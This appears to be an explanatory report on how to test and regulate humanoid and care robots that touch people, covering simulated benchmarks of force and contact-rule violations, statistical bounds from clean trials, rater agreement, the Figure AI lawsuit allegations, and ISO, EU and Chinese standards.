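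|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | Tabletop | 97.6% | 82.0% | 17.0% | 0.104 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | Tabletop | 94.2% | 72.0% | 24.0% | 0.169 |
| OpenVLA-7B | Tabletop | 69.4% | 77.4% | 10.8% | 0.174 |
| π0 | Kitchen | 32.4% | 44.1% | 12.3% | 0.318 |
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | Kitchen | 43.1% | 52.0% | 20.0% | 0.255 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Kitchen | 81.9% | 50.1% | 37.7% | 0.233 |

Fifteen models completed more than 90% of the tabletop tasks but broke a rule in 18% to 28% of their runs. In the kitchens, between 38% and 56% of each model's successful runs broke at least one rule. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 completed nearly twice as many kitchen tasks as GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 but was no better at keeping the rules.

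Robots can succeed without being rough. Across both benchmarks, they broke a rule in 58% of failed runs and 22% of successful ones. But when the task was to move something from a drawer to the counter, they broke a rule in every successful run, whichever model controlled them, so the task or the rule may be at fault.

### Is 200 newtons the right limit?

Fan and colleagues base the 200-newton limit on ISO/TS 15066, which covers force on human bodies, but their simulated rooms contain no people. Pushing a cupboard with 250 newtons may do no harm, but far less force could break a wine glass. For a person, 200 newtons is very high. It exceeds the 2016 clamping limits for the face, chest, forearm and palm, and it is 40 times the limit for pressing on the father's forearm. Fan and colleagues say the number is a stand-in and not a threshold for certifying robots.

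The results depend heavily on this force limit. Lowering it to 100 newtons reduces the average share of kitchen runs without a violation from 49% to 26%, and raising it to 500 increases the share to 77%. Fan and colleagues conclude that moderate changes to the thresholds leave the ranking of the models largely intact. That is true on average, but partly because some changes, such as a higher limit on joint torque, affected no runs. When they raised the force limit to 500 newtons, the safest model lost or shared first place in all five sets of tasks.

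Many of the violations were also brief. In a typical tabletop run that broke the force limit, the force exceeded it for a single 50-millisecond step. The simulator calculates contact once per step, which can distort such brief peaks. Counting only violations that last at least two steps removes 64% of the tabletop force violations and 30% of the kitchen ones. Even with these excluded, 26% to 46% of successful kitchen runs broke some rule, so the finding that success can hide violations still holds. The benchmark gives no violation rate for contact with people.

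### A simulated bath

*A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human–Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) simulates a person lying on a nursing bed. The simulated person has a jointed skeleton covered in soft tissue, so an arm gives way and moves when the robot pushes it. To make the tissue realistic, the researchers had a real robot arm push the forearm and abdomen of a care manikin, recorded the force at each depth, and tuned the simulation to match. They used the forearm's values for the upper arm.

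The seven tasks consist of touching, scrubbing or pushing the forearm, upper arm or abdomen. Each method attempted each task 20 times, for a total of 140 runs. The robot's software received only what cameras and the robot's own sensors would provide, while the scoring program could also read the forces and joint angles inside the simulation.

He et al. counted a run as physically valid if the robot completed the task, touched the right region and stayed within a force limit. They set each limit at 35% of the published pain limit, which gives 35 newtons for the arm and 21 newtons for the abdomen.

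| Method | Completed the task | Also touched the right region within the force limit | Median peak force (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model choosing among scripted movements | 72.9% | 56.4% | 19.5 |
| VoxPoser, which plans paths with language and vision models | 27.9% | 27.9% | 1.5 |
| π0.5, a VLA without training for this task | 0.7% | 0% | 15.4 |

The scripted method completed 102 runs, but 23 exceeded the force limit. If the limits were set at 20% of the pain values, only 35% of its runs would pass. VoxPoser stayed within the limits mostly because it did too little. It touched the forearm in 57 of 60 runs but completed the task in only 20, often failing because it pressed too lightly to scrub or push anything. π0.5 never touched the correct part of the body, yet the ordinary success check passed one of its runs, so a test of contact norms has to check the region separately.

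The combined score leaves out the person's joint angles, although He and colleagues measured them. In the pushing task, the median run of every method took a joint past its limit by less than a tenth of a degree, which may be an artifact of the simulation. But a robot that wrenched the father's bad shoulder with moderate force could pass this test.

The force limits are also lenient for a bath. Half of the scripted method's contacts peaked at 19.5 newtons or more, about eight times the average force Cody used to wipe people's forearms. He and colleagues did not measure comfort, and their simulated person can't refuse to be touched.

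### How many clean trials are enough

None of VoxPoser's 39 successful runs exceeded the force limit, but this doesn't show that it never would. Suppose each contact breaks a norm with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n contacts without a violation is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

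If a robot breaks the norm in none of n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its violation rate is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 39 clean runs, the exact bound is about 7%. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one contact in 100,000 breaks the norm, a tester needs about 300,000 contacts with no violations, or about 474,000 with one.

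At 40 contacts per dressing, 300,000 contacts would take 7,500 dressings, or one every morning for 20 years. A hundred test robots working at that rate could finish in 75 days. The result would reassure a single household, which would see a violation at most about once in seven years. But 10,000 such robots could still produce four violations a day. That may be tolerable for pushes of 6 newtons instead of 5, but not for a hand on someone's throat.

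The contacts in one dressing are not independent, because they involve the same man, cardigan and camera error. If violations within a dressing have a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction divides the number of contacts by 1 + 39 × 0.1, or 4.9. The 300,000 contacts then count as about 61,000 independent ones, and the bound rises to about one in 20,000.

Simulation makes it practical to run many trials, but the resulting bound on the violation rate applies to contact with simulated people. It applies to real people only as far as the simulated people behave like them.

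### New models and new users

Retraining the model weakens this evidence, because the clean record came from tests of the old version. Fan and colleagues gave π0.5 extra training on 607 pairs of tabletop runs, repeating the training three times with different random seeds. Both runs in each pair succeeded, but only one kept the rules. The share of test runs without a violation rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8% across the three trained models, and the best reached 94.5%. If the same recipe and data can produce models with such different violation rates, a test of one version is weak evidence of how often the next will break the rules.

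A company that updates its model every month would need 10,000 clean contacts a day to rebuild a record of 300,000 each time. It can avoid some of this work by enforcing the force limit with a filter and controller that stay the same between updates. Earlier tests of those parts remain relevant, although the new model may move the arm into positions the old one never used. The company should also keep a set of hard cases, such as a man who dozes off with one arm in a sleeve, and rerun them after every update.

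A new group of users causes a similar problem even if the software stays the same. Suppose 1% of the 300,000 test contacts were with frail people over 80. The bound for them then rests on 3,000 contacts and is only one in 1,000. If none of the testers was frail, there is no bound for frail people. They may move less predictably than the testers did. They may also need lower limits, in which case the test record is evidence that the robot keeps a rule that is wrong for them.

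### Incidents and impact tests

Records from everyday use could add to this evidence, but few about humanoids are public, and the best-known claims come from a lawsuit. *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company on November 21, 2025, alleging that it fired him for raising safety concerns. He also alleges that the F.02 humanoid produced more than twice the force needed to break an adult's skull in internal impact tests (Robotics and Automation News, 2025).

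The complaint also describes a robot that malfunctioned, punched a refrigerator and narrowly missed an employee. The gash in the steel door was a quarter of an inch deep according to Futurism, and three quarters of an inch according to Robotics and Automation News. Notebookcheck's *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Figure AI robots have the strength to fracture skulls* reports that Figure denies wrongdoing and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. These claims about the robots are allegations, not court findings.

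Even if the skull figure is accurate, it is hard to interpret without the robot's speed, the moving mass, the shape of the surface and the device that measured the force. Many factory robots could break a skull at full speed. The danger to people nearby depends on whether the robot can reach that force in the mode it uses around them.

According to the law firm DDG, the complaint also alleges that Figure had no formal system for recording incidents and near misses. If so, the company would struggle to calculate a violation rate, which requires counts of both violations and contacts. Near misses are useful because they are more common than injuries. A company that logged every contact above half the force limit could notice a change in the robot's behaviour before it hurt anyone.

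Lawsuits over simpler machines are limited evidence for the same reason. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) reports a woman's allegation that a delivery robot repeatedly struck and injured her. Even if a court agrees with her, the case won't show how many people such robots pass without contact.

### Testing whether a touch was appropriate

A force sensor can't measure whether the father wanted the robot's hand on his shoulder. To test that kind of norm, a developer can show people two versions of a scene that differ in only one field. For example, a robot guides a man's arm into a sleeve while he is awake in one version and asleep in the other. If people find the second version much less acceptable but the robot would behave the same way in both, it has missed the norm. Cody's forearm experiment similarly changed only the stated purpose of the touch, with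 the advantage that participants felt the touch instead of watching it.

Before using such ratings, the developer has to check whether the raters agree. Raw agreement can be misleading. Suppose two people each judge 100 scenes, each calls 90 of them acceptable, and they give the same answer for 90. If they had answered at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

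κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Most scenes in such a test are harmless, so the raters can agree on nearly all the scenes and still disagree about the few harmful ones.

A low kappa can mean that the raters were careless, that the question was vague, or that people have different norms. Asking the same raters again a few weeks later helps to tell these apart. If each rater repeats their earlier answers but still differs from the others, the raters probably have different norms.

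A tester can check what people say about a robot's touch against what they do, by counting how often they flinch, pull away, push the robot or say "stop". If nobody withdraws, that is only weak evidence that they welcome the touch. The tester can also measure the robot's response, for example by having an actor say "stop" at random moments and timing how long the robot's hand takes to let go. If it lets go in time in all of 59 attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is just under 5%.

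Tests also have to last longer than most experiments on robot touch, which often end within an hour. People may get used to a touch that alarmed them at first, or grow tired of one that amused them. In a long trial, people who dislike the robot may also drop out. Suppose 70 people rate its touch 4 out of 5 and 30 rate it 2, for an average of 3.4. If the 30 leave, the average rises to 4 even though no one has changed their mind. The tester should therefore count everyone who started and ask those who left why.

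### Are majority ratings the correct answer?

Benchmarks need an answer key, and a common one is whatever most raters chose. Because a social norm is a shared rule, what most people in a group expect is direct evidence of the norm. Pooling many answers also reduces the effect of careless raters and is better than relying on the developer's own taste.

But a majority of raters can establish only the norms that people share. People also set terms for their own bodies, and raters can't overrule the father about his neck. Suppose 70% of people accept a robot's hand on their shoulder and 30% don't. A robot that puts its hand on everyone's shoulder agrees with the majority every time, but it touches three people in ten against their wishes. The majority view may also not represent the people the robot will wash, if the raters are mostly young and healthy and those people are not.

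Some mistakes are worse than others. If an unwanted touch is ten times as bad as the nuisance of being asked, the robot should ask first whenever more than 10% of people would object. In an answer key that records only the majority view, a touch that 51% of people accept has the same entry as one that 99% accept.

A benchmark should keep the full spread of ratings. When nearly all raters agree, the benchmark can reasonably treat their answer as correct. When they are split, it should count "ask the person" as correct, and it should fail a robot that follows the majority of raters rather than the answer the person gives.

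## Standards and law for robots that touch the public

Even a developer with good test results has to show them to buyers and regulators in a form they recognise. Conformity means that a product meets a stated set of requirements, such as a safety standard. Often the manufacturer checks this itself and signs a declaration. In other cases an independent body examines the design or tests a sample, and then issues a certificate. (ISO writes standards but doesn't certify anything.)

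A certificate attests that one model of robot met one edition of a standard, for the use the manufacturer described. If the standard doesn't require a robot to ask before touching someone, a certified robot could still dress a man while he sleeps. Conformity doesn't protect the manufacturer in court either, and the man could still sue for battery. BSI, the British standards body, warns in its foreword to *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014) that users of the document are responsible for applying it correctly and that compliance gives no immunity from legal obligations.

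Companies can usually ignore a standard unless a law or contract requires it. In the European Union, manufacturers may choose their own way to prove that a machine meets the law, but following a harmonised standard gives them a presumption of conformity.

### Which standard covers which robot

| Where the robot works | ISO standard | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Factory, robot arm | ISO 10218 | Published in 2025 |
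| Factory, robot that has to balance | ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in June 2026 |
| Home, shop or hotel | ISO 13482 | 2014 edition published; revision a final draft in June 2026 |

The home humanoid belongs in the last row. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, including "mobile servant robots" that fetch and carry. The revision extends the standard to service robots in general, at work as well as at home. ISO registered the final draft for approval on July 24, 2025, and still listed it at that stage in June 2026. To pass, the draft needs approval from at least 75% of the national standards bodies that vote (ISO, 2026).

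Neither edition covers robots that are medical devices, and whether a robot is one can depend on what the manufacturer writes in the brochure. EU law counts a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to compensate for a disability, among other purposes. A robot that helps people dress could therefore be a service robot if it is sold to busy people, but might need to meet medical rules if it is sold to people who can't lift their arms.

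ISO 25785-1 is for robots that would fall over without power. Its backers pointed out in their proposal that ISO had no safety standard for such machines in industry, because ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around and ISO 13482 doesn't cover factories. The scope in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled entirely by an operator. For homes, ISO refers readers to ISO 13482.

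The first dedicated standard for balancing robots will not apply to tasks such as dressing a person, where a fall could do the most harm. A factory can keep people away from a humanoid that might topple, but a dressing robot has to stand over the person it is dressing. The ISO 13482 draft does have clauses on stability, including instability after a collision.

ISO has also begun work on *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a set of rules common to industrial and service robots. In April 2026 it was a working draft, which is an earlier stage than a committee draft. According to its scope, people of any age or ability may use service robots.

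### "Allowed contact"

*Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft standard that ISO sent out for a vote, accepts that service robots have to touch people. This is a change from factory standards, under which designers try to make contact unlikely. The draft has separate clauses for collisions and for physical contact during interaction, and others for mental stress, autonomous decisions, force control and people's awareness of the robot.

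ISO defines "allowed contact" as any contact with the robot that the manufacturer permits. This helps testers, who need to know which contacts the designer planned. But it lets the manufacturer give the permission that, in the contact norm, should come from the father. Under this definition, the robot's hand on his forearm could still be an allowed contact after he has told the robot to let go.

The draft has a similar gap for joint injuries. Its clause on injuries from moving a joint beyond its range is in the chapter on wearable robots, such as powered leg braces. A robot that pulls a person's sleeve could also wrench their shoulder, but it isn't worn, so its manufacturer would have to identify that hazard in its own risk assessment.

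In *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (IEEE Spectrum, 2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, criticises the revision. Lee mainly argues that the robot changes what the person does, which then changes what the robot perceives and does next. For example, the robot asks the father to lean forward, he leans too far and hides his arm from its camera, and it reaches around him to find the sleeve. The sequence could tip him out of the chair even if each movement passes a test by itself.

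According to Lee, the revision acknowledges hazards of this kind but has no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for them. The criticism doesn't apply to the whole draft, which has many clauses on verification and includes example tests for braking distance and boarding lifts. But Lee is right that these don't test how two parties adapt to each other. Such a test would need either many different people or simulated people who react realistically, and both are expensive.

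Lee also asks whose gait "sets the baseline" for normal behaviour. Older adults are the main intended users of care robots, but the working groups that write the standard don't systematically include them.

The committee has published little reasoning on these points. For the first edition, ISO (2014) explained that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits for impacts existed. That was a good reason in 2014. ISO/TS 15066 has since provided limits, but only for working adults, so a committee writing a standard for frail people still has little data to use.

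The 2024 draft's second reason is that risks vary with the type of robot, its purpose and how people install and use it. ISO therefore relies on a risk assessment for each product. The draft also tells designers to consider whether data in some older machinery standards suit the robot's intended users, "especially for elderly people and children". One of those standards covers how fast people approach machines and is the source of the usual figure of 1.6 metres a second for a walking person. The warning should keep designers from copying factory figures without thinking, but it doesn't give them replacement figures.

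### Writing down social behaviour

Some engineers want standards for how a robot behaves around people as well as for how hard it hits them. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) presents the findings of a study group at IEEE, the engineering association. The group's framework consists of a shared classification of humanoids, measures of stability, and guidance on interaction between people and robots. The guidance includes perceived safety, meaning whether people feel safe, which can differ from whether they actually are safe.

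Under one proposal, three standards organisations would divide the work, with ASTM leading on test methods, IEEE on performance measures and ISO on safety thresholds. But a contact norm needs all three at once. A rule such as "let go quickly when asked" is useless until someone defines letting go, devises a test and sets a time limit. The three organisations could easily finish these tasks in different years.

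Prather and Keller also point out that helping an elderly person out of bed goes beyond the existing standard for collaborative robots. The average humanoid they surveyed was 163 centimetres tall and weighed 66 kilograms. All but two had hard shells of metal, carbon fibre or plastic, which are poorly suited to holding a person.

*Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots*, a survey of experts by the HRI4Humanoids working group, describes the group's plan to write standard terms and technical specifications for touch (haptics) and six other kinds of social behaviour. The others are the use of distance (proxemics), eye movement, pointing, gestures and posture, the sound of the voice, and timing.

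The group defines haptics as nonverbal communication through touch, which includes a comforting pat but not wiping someone's arm, unless the wipe also conveys something. Its work would therefore exclude most of what a care robot does with its hands. The safety standards cover the force of a wipe, but not whether the person wants to be touched there. The group could fix this by adding functional touch to its definition.

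It is also consulting experts on human and robot behaviour, who can explain what researchers know about touch, but people who need help with washing know other things, such as which part of a bath is humiliating. If the group consulted nobody else, Lee's complaint about ISO's working groups would apply here too.

A common vocabulary would help, since studies of comfortable distance are hard to compare. If every manufacturer had to report two distances, the closest approach users tolerate and the distance they like for talking, buyers could at least compare robots.

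### European law from January 2027

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces a 2006 directive and applies from January 20, 2027, a date the EU corrected from January 14. It adds a requirement on moving parts for machines that share a space with people. Manufacturers must prevent both dangerous contact and "the psychological stress that may be caused by the interaction with the machine", using measures suited to how closely people and the machine work together.

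The old directive also covered stress, but under ergonomics, where it required reducing the strain on the operator. An operator is someone who runs, adjusts, cleans or moves a machine. That might describe the daughter, who gave the order, but hardly her father, who only has his arm in the sleeve. The new clause on contact isn't restricted to operators, so he has a better claim to protection under it.

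The regulation sets no numerical limit for stress and no method for measuring it. Skin conductance would be a poor measure, because it also rises when people are pleased or surprised. A manufacturer could reasonably cite slow approaches, a visible stop button and trials in which few people pulled away as evidence of compliance, and an inspector who disagreed would have no limit to cite. Standards are supposed to fill in such details, and the 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has an annex linking its clauses to the regulation's requirements. Following the standard would create a presumption of conformity only after the European Commission lists the published version in the EU's Official Journal.

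The regulation also has a requirement for machines with self-evolving behaviour, its term for some systems based on machine learning. Where relevant, they must respond to people appropriately and tell operators what they are about to do and why. This is close to a contact norm, but a robot can meet it by saying "I'm going to take your left arm now" and taking the arm without waiting for an answer.

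Whether the EU's AI Act classes a robot's learned model as high-risk depends on what the model does. Under the Machinery Regulation, an outside body must assess a system with self-evolving behaviour if it uses machine learning to ensure a safety function, such as stopping for people. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes such a system as high-risk and requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties apply to AI in products from August 2027 under the 2024 text. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest, and lawmakers have also debated whether machinery law alone should govern AI in machines. Manufacturers therefore need to check the current text of both laws.

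These rules give manufacturers a reason to keep learned models out of safety functions. If a filter with fixed formulas limits the force and a conventional sensor stops the robot, the planning model may not need outside assessment under either law. This is good for preventing injury, but the planning model also judges whether the father said yes. The law probably doesn't treat that judgement as a safety function, in which case no outside body has to examine it.

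The AI Act bans AI systems, in any product, that use manipulative techniques or exploit someone's age or disability to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. A robot that strokes a lonely man's hand until he signs away his savings could well fall under the ban. One that pats him until he takes his usual tablets probably wouldn't, because any harm is hard to identify, even though he never agreed to be patted.

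### China's first humanoid standards

China has moved faster than ISO on humanoids. Its market regulator approved six national standards in Announcement No. 43 of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). They take effect on April 1, 2027. Five set technical requirements, from perception and planning to movement and handling objects, and the sixth covers simulated testing. 金融界's *越疆参与起草两项人形机器人国家标准，首批6项已发布并将于2027年4月1日起实施* (2026) reports that the standards on movement and handling are voluntary.

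A voluntary standard recommends a top speed of 0.5 metres a second when a humanoid comes near a person, which is its most relevant figure for contact. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) calls this limit a safety red line, a strong term for a recommendation.

A speed of 0.5 metres a second is also too high to make a collision harmless. By the collision formula used for the ISO limits, a humanoid with an effective mass of 30 kilograms that walked into someone's chest at that speed would hit with a force of about 330 newtons. That is above the 2016 limit for such a bump and about three times the limit supported by the Fraunhofer volunteers' data. The speed makes sense as a way to give the robot and the person more time to react, provided the robot stops.

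Most of the other published figures cover how well a robot performs tasks. A humanoid should pick up rigid objects successfully at least 90% of the time, and soft or fragile ones at least 85%. If a robot only just meets the second figure and its failures are independent, it will miss at least one of two sleeves in about 28% of dressings. Some of those misses could hurt the person, because the hand may close on skin rather than air.

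E Lei, who works at the Beijing centre that led drafting of the movement standard, describes the figures as minimum requirements. The drafters settled on them in discussions with leading manufacturers, start-ups and organisations that use the robots. The Beijing Daily interview doesn't mention anyone such a robot might wash or dress.

Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft government guideline from August that aims for at least 100 humanoid robot standards by 2028, including standards on ethics and on assessing social impact. Those could eventually cover touch, though the draft proposes which standards to write without yet specifying what they should require.

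A separate Chinese standard gives every humanoid a single identity number from manufacture to scrapping. In Economic Information Daily's *加速产业规模化 具身智能标准持续完善* (2026), Yu Xiuming of a state standards institute explains that responsibility is unclear when something goes wrong during human-robot interaction or after a software update. The number helps investigators identify the robot that hurt someone and its maker. To tell whether the robot broke a contact norm, they would also need its software version and a record of what it touched and what the person had permitted.

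### A legal minimum or local custom?

Few people object to mandatory limits on injury. Whether the law should also require robots to follow social contact norms is more contentious.

One argument for a legal minimum is that the person a robot touches is often not the person who bought it. A daughter who buys a robot for her father can compare models and return one she dislikes, but he gets whichever one she chose. Competition may not help him either, because asking permission takes time and a robot that skips the question looks faster in a demonstration. If every robot had to ask, no manufacturer would lose sales by it. Lee adds that timing matters, because companies' assumptions become much harder to change once they are built into products.

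Some people would leave contact norms to users and local custom, and strong evidence supports them on distance and greetings. Preferences vary far more within a country than between national averages, so any number in a standard would suit only some people. Preferences can also change faster than committees can revise a standard, as they did during the pandemic. The second edition of ISO 13482 is still unfinished more than a decade after the first.

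The research is also thin. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrate on physical safety, with fewer on standards or on social and ethical questions. The forearm experiment is among the best evidence on the purpose of touch, but it tested 56 young adults once, so it would be rash to base a law for everyone over 80 on it.

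These objections have much less force against rules that let each person decide than against rules that fix what people should like. "Stay 1.2 metres away" would be a bad law, but "let go when the person says stop" lets the father choose the distance, the greeting and the body region. A legal minimum could require a robot to wait for a yes before the first touch, outside emergencies and authorised care, to keep a list of forbidden regions through software updates, and to tell people when a remote operator takes over. An inspector can test whether a robot meets these requirements without knowing anyone's preferences.

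A standard that requires robots to wait for permission before touching someone still has to account for local custom, because people signal yes and no in different ways. In Bulgaria a nod can mean no, so a robot there that took a nod as permission could grasp the arm of someone who had just refused. The signals a robot accepts therefore need local settings, even if the duty to wait for permission is the same everywhere.

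A more serious worry is that manufacturers would meet a duty to ask before touching someone as cheaply as they could. Websites in Europe have to ask before storing most tracking cookies, and many people now click "accept" without reading. A robot that asks the same question before helping with each sleeve could train the father to say yes just to get it over with. Regulators could reduce this risk by testing how a robot handles refusal more strictly than how it asks. A robot would fail if it asked again a minute after being refused, if it made refusing slower than agreeing, or if it did the rest of its work worse for someone who had refused to let it touch his neck.
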